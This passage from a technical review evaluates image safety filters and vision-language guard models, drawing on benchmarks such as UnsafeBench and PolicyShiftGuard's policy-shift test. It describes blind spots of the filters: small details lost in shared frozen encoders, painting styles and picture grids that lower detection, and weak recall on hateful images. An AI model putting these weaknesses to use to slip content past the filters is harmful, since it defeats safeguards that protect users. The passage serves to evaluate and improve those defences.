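The table follows UnsafeBench's list of backbones (the networks that produce the embedding) and adds the version where the developers or other researchers name it. "ViT-L/14" means a "large" vision transformer that divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels.

| Classifier | Backbone | How the developers set the head | Training pictures | Encoder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
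| Q16 | CLIP | Learned prompts | Real photographs | ViT-B/16 in the original study, ViT-L/14 by default in the code |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | Linear heads | Generated | UnsafeBench does not name it |
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP | Fixed text embeddings | None | ViT-L/14 |
| LAION's detector | CLIP | Trained layers | Real pictures from LAION-400M | ViT-L/14, with a separate head for ViT-B/32 |
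| NudeNet | Xception | Trained with the whole network | Real pictures | Not CLIP |

With their default settings, at least three of the four CLIP-based classifiers use ViT-L/14. Someone who follows the original Q16 study instead of its code would use a different encoder from the one the other two use. "Q16" can also refer to more than one head, because the MultiHeaded repository includes both the original Q16 prompts and a fine-tuned version.

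Two filters with different weights can still be related through their encoders' training. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, including ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, on the same 400 million image-text pairs with the same loss. If the captions rarely mention something, training did little to make any of these versions represent it.

Other groups have trained their own versions. OpenCLIP, the best-known of these projects, used LAION's public data, including a set of 2 billion image-text pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP had been used to filter those 2 billion pairs. Pairs that OpenAI's model scored as poor matches were more likely to be removed before OpenCLIP's training, so OpenCLIP may have had fewer chances to learn what the first model got wrong. How much this affects safety filters has to be measured, because it can't be determined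 from the weights alone.

A head works only with the encoder it was made for. LAION's code has one head for the 768 numbers that ViT-L/14 outputs and another for the 512 from ViT-B/32, and nousr (2023) published one for the 1,024 from ViT-H/14. Matching the length of the list is not enough, because two encoders trained separately can put the same content in quite different positions in it. An operator who replaces an encoder therefore has to retrain or recompute every head that depends on it.

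### What a frozen encoder settles in advance

Any classifier head gives two pictures with the same embedding the same score, so if one is unsafe and the other is safe, every head on that encoder gets one of them wrong. Training the head on more labelled pictures or adding layers to it doesn't help. If the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16 and LAION's detector used the same encoder, each would give both pictures the same answer, though the three might disagree on what that answer is.

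Two pictures rarely have exactly the same embedding, because an embedding has hundreds of numbers and any change in the picture usually changes some of them a little. A head could in principle use these small differences to tell the pictures apart, but it may need large weights to do so. For a linear head, the scores of two pictures before squeezing can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their embeddings. If w has length 10 and the embeddings are 0.02 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.2, which moves p from 0.50 to 0.55. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.90 takes a difference of 2.2, so w would need a length of at least 110. Such a head would also magnify other small differences eleven times as much, including those unrelated to safety. Learning which differences matter takes many labelled examples, and the reason for using CLIP was to need only a few.

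The training objective suggests which differences are likely to be small. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for each image out of 32,768. For a wedding photograph, a caption that mentions the couple and perhaps the place is enough. Captions hardly ever mention a hateful symbol on a guest's sleeve, so the objective gives little reward for recording it. Radford and colleagues also trained on random crops of each picture, so an object near the edge was sometimes missing while the caption stayed the same. Both the captions and the cropping would tend to make the embedding describe the scene as a whole, though this is an inference from how CLIP learns, not a measurement of these cases.

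Rando and colleagues describe the effect for the Stable Diffusion checker. When only a few of a picture's many details relate to nudity, its embedding lies far from that of the word "nudity". Suppose an operator adds the concept "gore" with a threshold of 0.19, and a close-up of a wound has a similarity of 0.25 with it, while a festival crowd has 0.10. If the wound appeared in a corner of the crowd scene, and the embedding were an average that gave the wound a weight of one fifth, the similarity would be 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13. Scaling the average back to length 1 would raise that to about 0.16 if the two parts had unrelated embeddings, and to less if they were alike. The filter would therefore pass the picture, although it would block the close-up. CLIP doesn't literally average the parts of a picture, but it does have to combine them into a single list of numbers.

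Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into parts and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. Checking nine parts takes nine passes through the encoder and produces more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, independently of one another, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6% of harmless pictures.

CLIP's embeddings can also contain associations unrelated to what the policy forbids. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures with the prompt "A photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool wearing a swimsuit". The checker blocked eight, although they considered none explicit. When they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Every blocked picture in their examples exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also came close to "uncensored" and "18+". These words describe how people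 label a picture more than what it shows, so CLIP plausibly learned the link from the text around pictures of Trump.

With only eight blocks in 15 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Stable Diffusion may also have drawn the politicians in different poses, so their faces may not be the only difference. But swimwear alone can't explain the result, and other harmless pictures have also triggered the checker. Two abstract images matched both a special concept and "nude". *Attention Shift* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024) reports black images for various harmless prompts but doesn't give a rate.

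The false alarms for Trump have a different cause from the missed wound, and they need not affect every filter on the same encoder. A picture of a clothed man in a pool and a nude picture probably have quite different embeddings. The checker confuses them because it measures only how close a picture is to a word, and raising the "nsfw" threshold to prevent these false alarms would also let some explicit pictures through. A trained head could learn from a few labelled examples that the association is irrelevant and give it a negative weight. Two filters on the same encoder can therefore disagree about such a picture, but a detail that barely registers in the embedding is hard for both to detect.

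Developers can avoid this limit by retraining the encoder along with the head, or by giving the head numbers from the encoder's earlier layers, which may preserve details that the final embedding loses. Both options give up some of the savings, and retraining may help little when labels are few. In Schramowski and colleagues' test, with about 1,500 training pictures, retraining the whole ResNet-50 improved on a linear head by only two to three percentage points, and results varied by about two points between data splits.

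## Vision-language models as filters

A vision-language model (VLM) uses a full language model in place of a CLIP-based filter's small head. The operator writes the safety policy in ordinary words, sends it to the model along with the picture, and gets the verdict back as text. Developers call a VLM used this way a guard model. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, without training a new head. But the picture still passes through a vision encoder first, so a guard model can inherit the encoder's weaknesses, as Q16 does.

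### From picture to written verdict

The encoder in a typical VLM divides the picture into small squares and outputs an embedding for each one, where a CLIP-based filter gets a single embedding for the whole picture. A small trained layer called the projection then converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for its tokens (words or pieces of words). If vᵢ is the embedding of square i, the simplest projection multiplies it by a table of weights P:

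uᵢ = P · vᵢ

The language model processes the converted squares, the policy and the question as one sequence, and then predicts the next token of the reply.

Giving each square of a picture its own embedding should help a VLM notice small details. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a guard on pictures of up to 2,048 squares, each 28 by 28 pixels. A tattoo 56 pixels wide would fill about four of those squares, so it would have its own embeddings even in a crowded scene. A VLM has to treat two pictures alike only if their embeddings match in every square. It will still miss the detail if the encoder doesn't record it or the language model doesn't use it.

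PolicyShiftGuard, the guard model that Song and colleagues trained, outputs "false" if the policy allows the picture, and "true" with a category number if it doesn't. The first token gives the verdict, so an operator can convert the model's scores for "true" and "false" into a probability and filter pictures by comparing it with a threshold. If "true" scores 2 and "false" scores 1, the probability of "true" is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73%.

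General-purpose VLMs may reply in whole sentences, which are harder to use as labels. Qu and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted refusals as unsafe, because the picture had presumably triggered the model's own safeguards, and randomly labeled the 0.1% of replies that were uncertain. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took them about 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, checking the 3 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reports would cost about $60 million a week.

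### Which guards start from the same encoder

Developers usually build a guard model by taking an existing VLM, called the base model, and training it further on safety examples, so the guard starts with the base model's encoder. The table groups open guards by the base model that their developers or Zhu and colleagues report. The numbers in the names are sizes in billions of weights.

| Base model | Guards built on it | Encoder during guard training |
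|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B, PolicyShiftGuard 7B, ProGuard 7B, SafeQwen2.5-VL 7B | Reportedly frozen in GuardReasoner-VL, unconfirmed for the others |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B, PolicyShiftGuard 3B | Reportedly frozen in GuardReasoner-VL, unconfirmed for the other |
| LLaVA | PerspectiveVision, SafeLLaVA 13B | CLIP in PerspectiveVision's base, unconfirmed whether frozen |
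| InternVL2.5 2B and 8B | SafeVision 2B and 8B | Unconfirmed |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama Guard 4 12B | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B and 7B | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B | ResponseGuard 2B | Frozen |

Four guards from four projects start from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so they began with the same image encoder. If an operator runs two of them together and neither project changed that encoder, both language models receive the same information about every picture, even though their safety training differs.

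In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) froze the encoder in ResponseGuard and writes that GuardReasoner-VL also uses a frozen one. For the other guards, the base model identifies the encoder's source, but not whether training changed it. LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2 also appear in many comparisons. An operator who wants one of them as an independent second opinion should first check which encoder it uses.

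PerspectiveVision, the guard model that Qu and colleagues built, is based on LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, as do the older filters Q16 and Stable Diffusion's checker. Its language model may get more out of CLIP's output than a small head does, but it can't recover anything that CLIP left out.

### Training a guard on labelled images

Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision on 80% of UnsafeBench, roughly 8,100 pictures, with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes much less computing than retraining all of LLaVA. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the trained model uses:

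W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 8, then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in W.

Each training example consists of a picture, a prompt and the correct reply. The prompt lists unsafe categories with their definitions, and the reply says whether the picture is unsafe and under which category. The researchers randomly removed some of the irrelevant categories from each prompt and shuffled the rest, because a guard trained on the same 11 categories in the same order could learn to ignore the list.

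They then added examples with flipped labels. Suppose a picture of a swastika is labeled "hate". In an ordinary example, the prompt lists hate among other categories, and the correct reply is "unsafe" with hate as the reason. In a flipped example, the prompt lists only categories the picture doesn't violate, such as spam and health, and the correct reply is "safe". Because the picture is the same, the guard can get both right only by using the list. Flipping turns unsafe examples into safe ones, and the researchers added examples to the smaller group to balance the two.

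Label flipping works only if the picture is acceptable under the shortened list. Qu and colleagues say they ensured this, but UnsafeBench records only each unsafe picture's main category. A picture of a racist attack might be labeled "hate" and also be violent, so a flipped example whose list still included violence would teach the guard to accept a violent picture. After training, PerspectiveVision did better on pictures from other collections than linear probes trained on the same images, and it resisted deliberate alterations better than the original LLaVA.

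Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, also remove categories from the prompt, but they train the model to still label an unsafe picture as unsafe when its category is missing, and to suggest a name for that category. This suits an operator that worries about harms nobody has listed yet. An operator that deliberately allows political pictures needs a guard that follows the list, as PerspectiveVision does.

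The researchers tested this by removing half the categories at random. On two sets of images, ProGuard 7B had F1 scores of 67 and 58 out of 100 for recognising that a picture's category was missing, against 57 and 48 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The names ProGuard suggested for the missing categories were poor, scoring 6 and 19 out of 100 for similarity to the right ones.

A guard trained to explain its verdicts learns from every word of the explanation as well as from the verdict, which is only a word or two. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, with a training loss of 2.0 on the verdict and 0.1 on each of the other 19. The verdict then accounts for 51% of the total loss (2.0 ÷ 3.9). Giving the verdict a weight of 10 would raise its share to 91% (20 ÷ 21.9). Xu and colleagues gave the verdict tokens a higher weight when they trained SafeVision. They found that accuracy rose with the weight up to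 a point, then fell because the model concentrated on the verdict at the expense of the rest of the reply.

### What a written policy adds

A definition in the prompt can help even without training. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, it reached an F1 of 0.61. Adding the definition of the relevant category raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71.

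A guard model trained on one policy may not adapt to another. Xu and colleagues tested LlavaGuard 34B on pictures of hangings and of weapons, using categories that its training hadn't covered, and it scored 0% on both. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 72% and 83%. Their own 8B guard matched general-purpose models on eight new categories when the prompt included a written policy and four examples described in words. The 2B version tended to keep using the categories from its training regardless of the prompt.

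Song and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether a guard's verdict changes when the policy does. It has 2,000 test cases, and each image appears with seven or eight prompts on average. Each prompt contains seven policies, one each for nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural sensitivity, privacy, and text in the image. The correct answer is "unsafe" if any of the seven forbids the image. Half the cases use 16 policies of the kind used to train PolicyShiftGuard, and the other half use 12 that the researchers held back from training.

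F1 is misleading on a test where about half the cases are violations, because a guard that labels every picture unsafe gets an F1 of about 67. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, without safety training, had an F1 of 65.9 on the familiar policies but an accuracy of exactly 50%.

Song and colleagues therefore added a policy shift score. For each image and category, they pair every policy that forbids the image with every policy that allows it, and count a pair as correct only if the guard judges the image correctly under both. If two policies forbid an image and three allow it, there are six pairs. A guard that labels the image unsafe under all five policies gets no pairs right. If it instead allows the image under one of the three permissive policies, it gets two of the six pairs right, or 33%. The final score is the average over all images and categories. Random guessing would score about 25%.

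| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Shift score, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Shift score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 52.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 1.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 51.4 | 4.8 | 50.2 | 4.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 51.6 | 10.8 | 51.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (no safety training) | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
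| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0 | not measured | 90.0 | not measured |

The first three guards scored well below random guessing on the shift score, which happens when a model's verdict on a picture barely changes with the policy. PolicyShiftGuard did much better, but its accuracy fell on new policies, from 86.3% to 69.9% for the 7B version and from 86.6% to 61.1% for the 3B. People did equally well on both halves. On the new policies, Gemini was more accurate than either version, but PolicyShiftGuard 7B had a higher shift score than Gemini. The rankings can differ because the shift score counts only pictures whose correct verdict changes within one category, while accuracy covers every case.

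PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. The first teaches it to follow written policies, with their order and labels shuffled. The second uses matched pairs, in which the same picture appears once with a policy that forbids it and once with one that allows it. Besides the usual training loss, the researchers penalise the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the forbidding policy by at least a margin m:

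pair loss = max(0, m − [s(forbidding) − s(allowing)])

With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, the loss is 0.5. The 7B model's average F1 across both halves of the test was 76.9 with this term and 59.2 without it. The second stage raised the 7B model's shift score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8.

PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage over the other models because the researchers labelled its training examples and the test cases by the same procedure, based on facts that three VLMs recorded about each picture. All three VLMs agreed on 97.5% of those facts, but they may share some mistakes, and a guard trained on their labels could learn them. On the edited image pairs from Piao and colleagues, which have different policies and human labels, PolicyShiftGuard 7B scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for its base model. This improvement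 was much smaller than the one on the researchers' own benchmark.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Moderators can read this explanation, and developers hope that reasoning step by step will make the models more accurate on ambiguous cases. It also makes them slower, because they must generate the explanation one token at a time.

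Reasoning does help models that have no safety training. On Song and colleagues' benchmark, it raised the average shift score of Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, from 4.4 to 17.8, but it also raised the time per picture from 0.09 to 20 seconds. The benefit disappeared when the researchers trained a 3B and a 7B model for the task. They trained one version of each model on 3,000 examples with reasoning and another on 3,000 with only the verdict. The version without reasoning had the higher average F1, by 4.3 points for the 3B model and 8.9 points for the 7B model. Both versions started from the same base model, so a better encoder can't explain the difference.

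Results from two other projects also suggest that a longer reply adds little. SafeVision 8B can give the verdict alone or add an explanation. Its average accuracy across six sets of unsafe pictures was 89.1% in both modes, but the explanation increased the time per picture from 65 to 313 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni with a reward for correct verdicts, and in one version they reduced the reward for fully correct replies longer than 250 tokens. That cut the 3B model's average reply from 281 to 177 tokens, while its F1 on harmful requests hardly changed (86.19 and 86.20). Those scores combine text, images, video and audio, so they don't isolate the effect on pictures.

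ResponseGuard, published in July 2026, has no reasoning step at all. Na designed it mainly to check an AI assistant's replies as they appear, though it can also check users' requests and pictures. The model processes the request, the reply and any picture in a single pass and reduces them to one embedding, h. The head compares h with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. It resembles Q16's pair of learned prompts, with several prompts on each side. For each side, with K reference vectors r₁ to r_K:

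z = log[ (1/K) × Σₖ exp(cos(h, rₖ) ÷ 0.2) ]

The probability of harm is σ(z_harm − z_safe), where σ is the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses. If the similarities are 0.1 and 0.3 on the safe side and 0.5, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 on the harmful side, then z_safe is 1.12, z_harm is 1.42, and the probability of harm is 57%.

Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL 3B and its "Eco" version, which writes slightly shorter reasoning. Na ran ResponseGuard but took the other two guards' scores from their official release. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the rows that combine several test sets are averages weighted by the size of each set.

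| Test | ResponseGuard 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | Eco version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, all | 77.31 | 76.56 | 77.14 |
| Replies, text only | 79.71 | 78.83 | 79.31 |
| Replies, with a picture | 71.60 | 71.19 | 72.01 |
| Requests, all | 75.91 | 78.71 | 77.39 |
| Requests, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 | 78.43 |
| Requests, with a picture (SPA-VL) | 82.41 | 86.47 | 85.82 |
| Harmful images (HarmImg) | 65.52 | 70.93 | 66.79 |

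ResponseGuard leads by less than one point on replies, which is too little to show that it is better but does show that a guard can match the reasoning models there without reasoning. A filter for generated pictures has no reply to check, and its job most resembles the test in the last row, where GuardReasoner-VL leads by 5.4 points. Na describes the last two rows as image-only tests, although Zhu and colleagues list SPA-VL as pictures paired with text. On HarmImg, the Eco version of GuardReasoner-VL scores 4.1 points below the standard one, a gap almost as large as the one between ResponseGuard and the standard version.

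ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict and GuardReasoner-VL took 10.12 seconds, about 150 times as long. An image adds a fixed 88 milliseconds. If neither figure already includes that time, ResponseGuard takes about 156 milliseconds to check a picture, and the ratio falls to about 65. The ratio also depends on how GuardReasoner-VL is run. Song and colleagues measured about 2.1 seconds for the same 3B model on their own system, which is still many times slower than ResponseGuard's single pass.

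### Does the encoder explain the gap on pictures?

Na suggests that ResponseGuard's weaker results on pictures may come from the frozen vision encoder and not from the lack of reasoning. Three measurements are consistent with this:

- ResponseGuard's precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while its recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%. It therefore raised more false alarms on pictures, as one might expect if it received unclear information about them.
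- When GuardReasoner-VL gave its verdict, only about 6% of its attention (the weight it places on each part of its input) went to the picture. An even spread would have given the picture 47%.
- The internal state of GuardReasoner-VL at the moment of its verdict separated harmful from harmless text much better than it separated harmful from harmless pictures. A simple classifier fitted to that state scored 90.9 on text and 75.0 on pictures, on a scale where 50 is chance.

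Na offers the frozen-encoder explanation as a hypothesis and never tested whether unfreezing an encoder improved the scores. Na did try adding a trainable path for visual information, but it didn't improve the overall score. A frozen encoder could explain why both guards do worse on pictures than on text. It can't by itself explain why GuardReasoner-VL beats ResponseGuard on pictures, because both have one. That difference could come from the quality of the two encoders, since the guards have different base models, or from their language models and training. Label errors could also contribute. The moderate agreement on UnsafeBench suggests that annotators might disagree more about pictures than about text, which would lower every guard's precision on pictures, whatever its encoder.

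There is better evidence that GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning rarely changes its verdict. Na had it generate its reasoning five times for the same input, and the verdict changed on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images. The length of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03). Reasoning may matter more for images, since the verdict changed more often there, and a stable verdict doesn't prove that the model would do as well without having learned to reason.

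ResponseGuard is more practical for an operator who wants to set a threshold, because its probabilities are spread out and fairly accurate. In contrast, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes has little effect. When Na limited GuardReasoner-VL's false alarms to 1% of safe content, the model kept about a tenth of its recall.

Spread-out scores also make it possible to identify uncertain cases for a second check. When Na set aside the half of cases on which ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate on the remaining images fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. Na proposes sending the uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model or a person. A reasoning model helps as a second check only if it gets information about the image that the first guard lacked, and a model built on the same frozen encoder would not get any.

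## Measured accuracy on generated images

UnsafeBench applied the same definitions and classifiers to real and generated images, so its results for the two can be compared directly. Qu and colleagues posted a first version in 2024 and published the study in 2025 at CCS, a computer security conference. The classifiers it tested are now old, but newer tests rarely separate real images from generated ones.

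### How UnsafeBench works

The researchers split the definitions of OpenAI's 11 categories into search terms and had a language model suggest ten more specific examples for each category. They searched two collections for the resulting 158 terms and kept the closest matches. LAION-5B supplied real pictures from web pages, and Lexica, a public gallery, supplied pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion and similar generators. After the researchers discarded the pictures they couldn't judge, 10,146 remained.

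| Source | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (real) | 3,228 | 1,832 | 36% |
| Lexica (generated) | 2,870 | 2,216 | 44% |

Even the safe images came from a search for unsafe content, so many of them probably look borderline. A classifier would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary holiday photographs.

The eight classifiers are the five conventional ones (Q16, MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet) and three vision-language models (GPT-4V and the smaller open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP). Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories that its documentation or training data covers, so a nudity filter isn't penalized for missing a swastika. This is fair to each classifier, but scores that cover different categories aren't directly comparable. The Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.785 on sexual content and GPT-4V scored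 0.709 on all 11 categories, but GPT-4V scored 0.847 on sexual content alone.

### Real and generated pictures side by side

The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Category | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
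| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4V | All 11 | 0.712 | 0.707 |
| LLaVA | All 11 | 0.426 | 0.634 |
| InstructBLIP | All 11 | 0.520 | 0.589 |

GPT-4V looks equally good overall on both kinds of picture, but its scores in some categories differ greatly. Its score fell from 0.827 to 0.422 on deception and from 0.718 to 0.171 on spam, but rose from 0.605 to 0.909 on political pictures.

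F1 also depends on how many of the test pictures are unsafe. With R for recall, A for the false-alarm rate and k for the number of safe pictures per unsafe one:

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R + k · A)

UnsafeBench has 1.76 safe pictures for every unsafe one among its real pictures, and 1.30 among its generated ones. This difference affects F1 scores. A classifier that caught 70% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones in both sets would score 0.68 on the real pictures and 0.71 on the generated ones. GPT-4V may therefore be slightly less accurate on generated pictures, even though its overall score is about the same on both sets. A filter that blocked every picture would score 0.53 on the real pictures and 0.61 on the generated ones, so if the overall scores pool all the pictures, InstructBLIP did slightly worse than that on both.

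### Why some classifiers do worse on generated pictures

Qu and colleagues attribute the declines to distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. The generated images in UnsafeBench were noisier and more complex than the real ones, with a lower signal-to-noise ratio and higher entropy. The two groups were also separated in a plot of their embeddings.

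To find out which differences mattered, the researchers collected the pictures the classifiers got wrong, sorted them into four clusters by their CLIP embeddings, and looked at the picture nearest the centre of each cluster. Many of the generated pictures showed nudity or fighting in the style of a painting, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures.

They then tested both features directly, starting with 40 realistic sexual or violent pictures that LAION's detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. They used an image generator to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and they also made grid versions in three sizes. After they removed every picture whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the painting style grew stronger and as the grids grew larger.

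Grids should be especially hard for a CLIP-based filter. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder ordinarily shrinks a picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 squares, so each small picture in a four-by-four grid gets 16 squares. An operator can avoid this by checking each picture before putting it into a grid.

The experiment shows that style and layout can change a verdict, but it probably overstates by how much. The classifiers had got all 17 originals right, so their accuracy could only fall, and some of those verdicts must have been narrow. Redrawing the same pictures in a photographic style would have shown how many verdicts change from redrawing alone, but the researchers didn't include this control. The result also depends on their rule that a painted nude is as unsafe as a photographed one, which is not part of every policy.

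Training on photographs can't explain every drop in score. The head of Stable Diffusion's checker wasn't trained on any pictures, yet its score fell about as much as that of LAION's detector, which was trained on real pictures. The checker's drop must have another cause, perhaps thresholds that suit photographs better or the way CLIP embeds paintings.

MultiHeaded did better on generated pictures than on real ones in every category that UnsafeBench scored for both, except hate. It was the only classifier trained specifically on generated pictures. Its training pictures came from Stable Diffusion and similar models, which also made most of Lexica's pictures, so its advantage might be smaller on pictures from a generator that neither set includes. LLaVA also did better on generated pictures, by 21 points overall, although it had no such training. The higher share of unsafe pictures among the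 generated ones can account for only a few of those points.

### The weak results on hate

The average F1 across the classifiers that cover each category was 0.76 on sexual content, 0.77 on shocking content and 0.35 on hate. Q16 scored highest on hate, at 0.533, followed by GPT-4V at 0.423.

These two scores come from different errors. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. With either classifier's rates and F1, the formula above gives a k of a little over 5, or roughly five safe pictures for every hateful one in this category. At that ratio, about 28% of the pictures GPT-4V flagged were hateful, against 43% for Q16. GPT-4V has the lower F1 but misses about half as many hateful pictures. Qu and colleagues note that misses may matter more to the companies that run these filters.

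The mix of pictures also lowers every classifier's score. A filter that blocked every picture in this category would get an F1 of about 0.27, compared with 0.61 on all the generated pictures. InstructBLIP got 0.270 and LLaVA 0.210, so neither did better. Scores on hate also fell from real to generated pictures, from 0.641 to 0.336 for Q16 and from 0.556 to 0.254 for GPT-4V. Some of that fall could come from a smaller share of hateful pictures in Lexica, so its size doesn't show how much worse the classifiers became at recognising hate.

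### Does training on generated pictures help?

Qu and colleagues advise training on generated pictures, and their guard model, PerspectiveVision, partly tests that advice. They trained it on four-fifths of UnsafeBench and compared it with two kinds of CLIP-based classifier trained on the same pictures, linear probes and learned prompts (the method behind Q16), and with GPT-4V, which was not trained on them. The table gives F1 scores.

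| Test pictures | PerspectiveVision | Linear probes | Learned prompts | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining fifth of UnsafeBench | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| MultiHeaded's training set (generated) | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Q16's training photographs | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.532 |
| NudeNet's training set | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm pictures | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
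| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Reported average, last five sets | 0.836 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.830 |

The linear probes did best on UnsafeBench's pictures but had the lowest average on the five other collections, so much of what they had learned applied only to UnsafeBench's pictures and labels. PerspectiveVision scored higher than the probes on those five, but its reported average is 0.006 above GPT-4V's. A plain average of the five scores gives a gap of 0.026 (0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V), so the reported averages presumably weight the collections in some way.

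The second row is the most relevant to a generator's operator because that collection consists entirely of generated pictures. PerspectiveVision scored highest, which Qu and colleagues credit to the generated pictures in its training, but it still scored 17 points lower on that collection than on UnsafeBench. Training on one collection of generated pictures did not make it perform as well on another, although the two collections also have different labels.

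### The limits of UnsafeBench

Three of the researchers labelled all the pictures, and their agreement was only moderate. They avoided outside workers because recognising hate symbols takes expertise and because they wanted to expose fewer people to the material. Most of the Lexica pictures come from versions of Stable Diffusion that are now several years old. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V, the strongest classifier in the test, with much newer models.

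The distribution shift between photographs and generated images may be different for newer generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran an open detector of AI-made images on pictures from seven generators. It recognised over 81% of the pictures from two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models as generated, but only 48% of those from Janus and 60% of those from VILA-U, two models that combine language understanding with image generation. If newer pictures look more like photographs, a safety classifier trained on photographs might do better on them than UnsafeBench suggests. This is only an inference, because differences that one detector misses can still affect another classifier. When Leng and colleagues retrained a detector from scratch on pictures from all seven generators, its accuracy exceeded 90% for each, so generated pictures still differ from real ones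 in ways a model can learn.

### Four figures near 90%

More recent studies report much higher figures than UnsafeBench. Leng and colleagues found that OpenAI's Moderation API, a general content-checking service, matched human labels 89.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues report accuracies of 92.0% and 91.3% for SafeVision on their own two datasets. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report 91.8% for a model with only 3 billion weights. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues report 90.8% for a method that uses GPT-5.4. These figures can't be ranked because the tests involve different tasks.

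| Study | Figure | Test pictures | What the classifier had besides the picture | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | 89.2% | 400 from seven open generators | No written policy | Verdicts that match human labels |
| Xu and colleagues | 91.3% | 2,863, of which 77% are generated | A list of categories | Correct classifications |
| Zhang and colleagues | 91.8% | Generated from the benchmark's own prompts | A description of the specific risk to look for | Correct classifications |
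| Zhu and colleagues | 90.8% | 500 harmful, from 2025 and 2026 generators | Conditions for five kinds of harm | Recall only |

Leng and colleagues tested three classifiers to choose one for counting unsafe pictures in a large experiment. Two people labelled 400 of the generated pictures and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Moderation API agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's checker on 59.0%. The margins of error are between three and five percentage points, so the order of the three is reliable.

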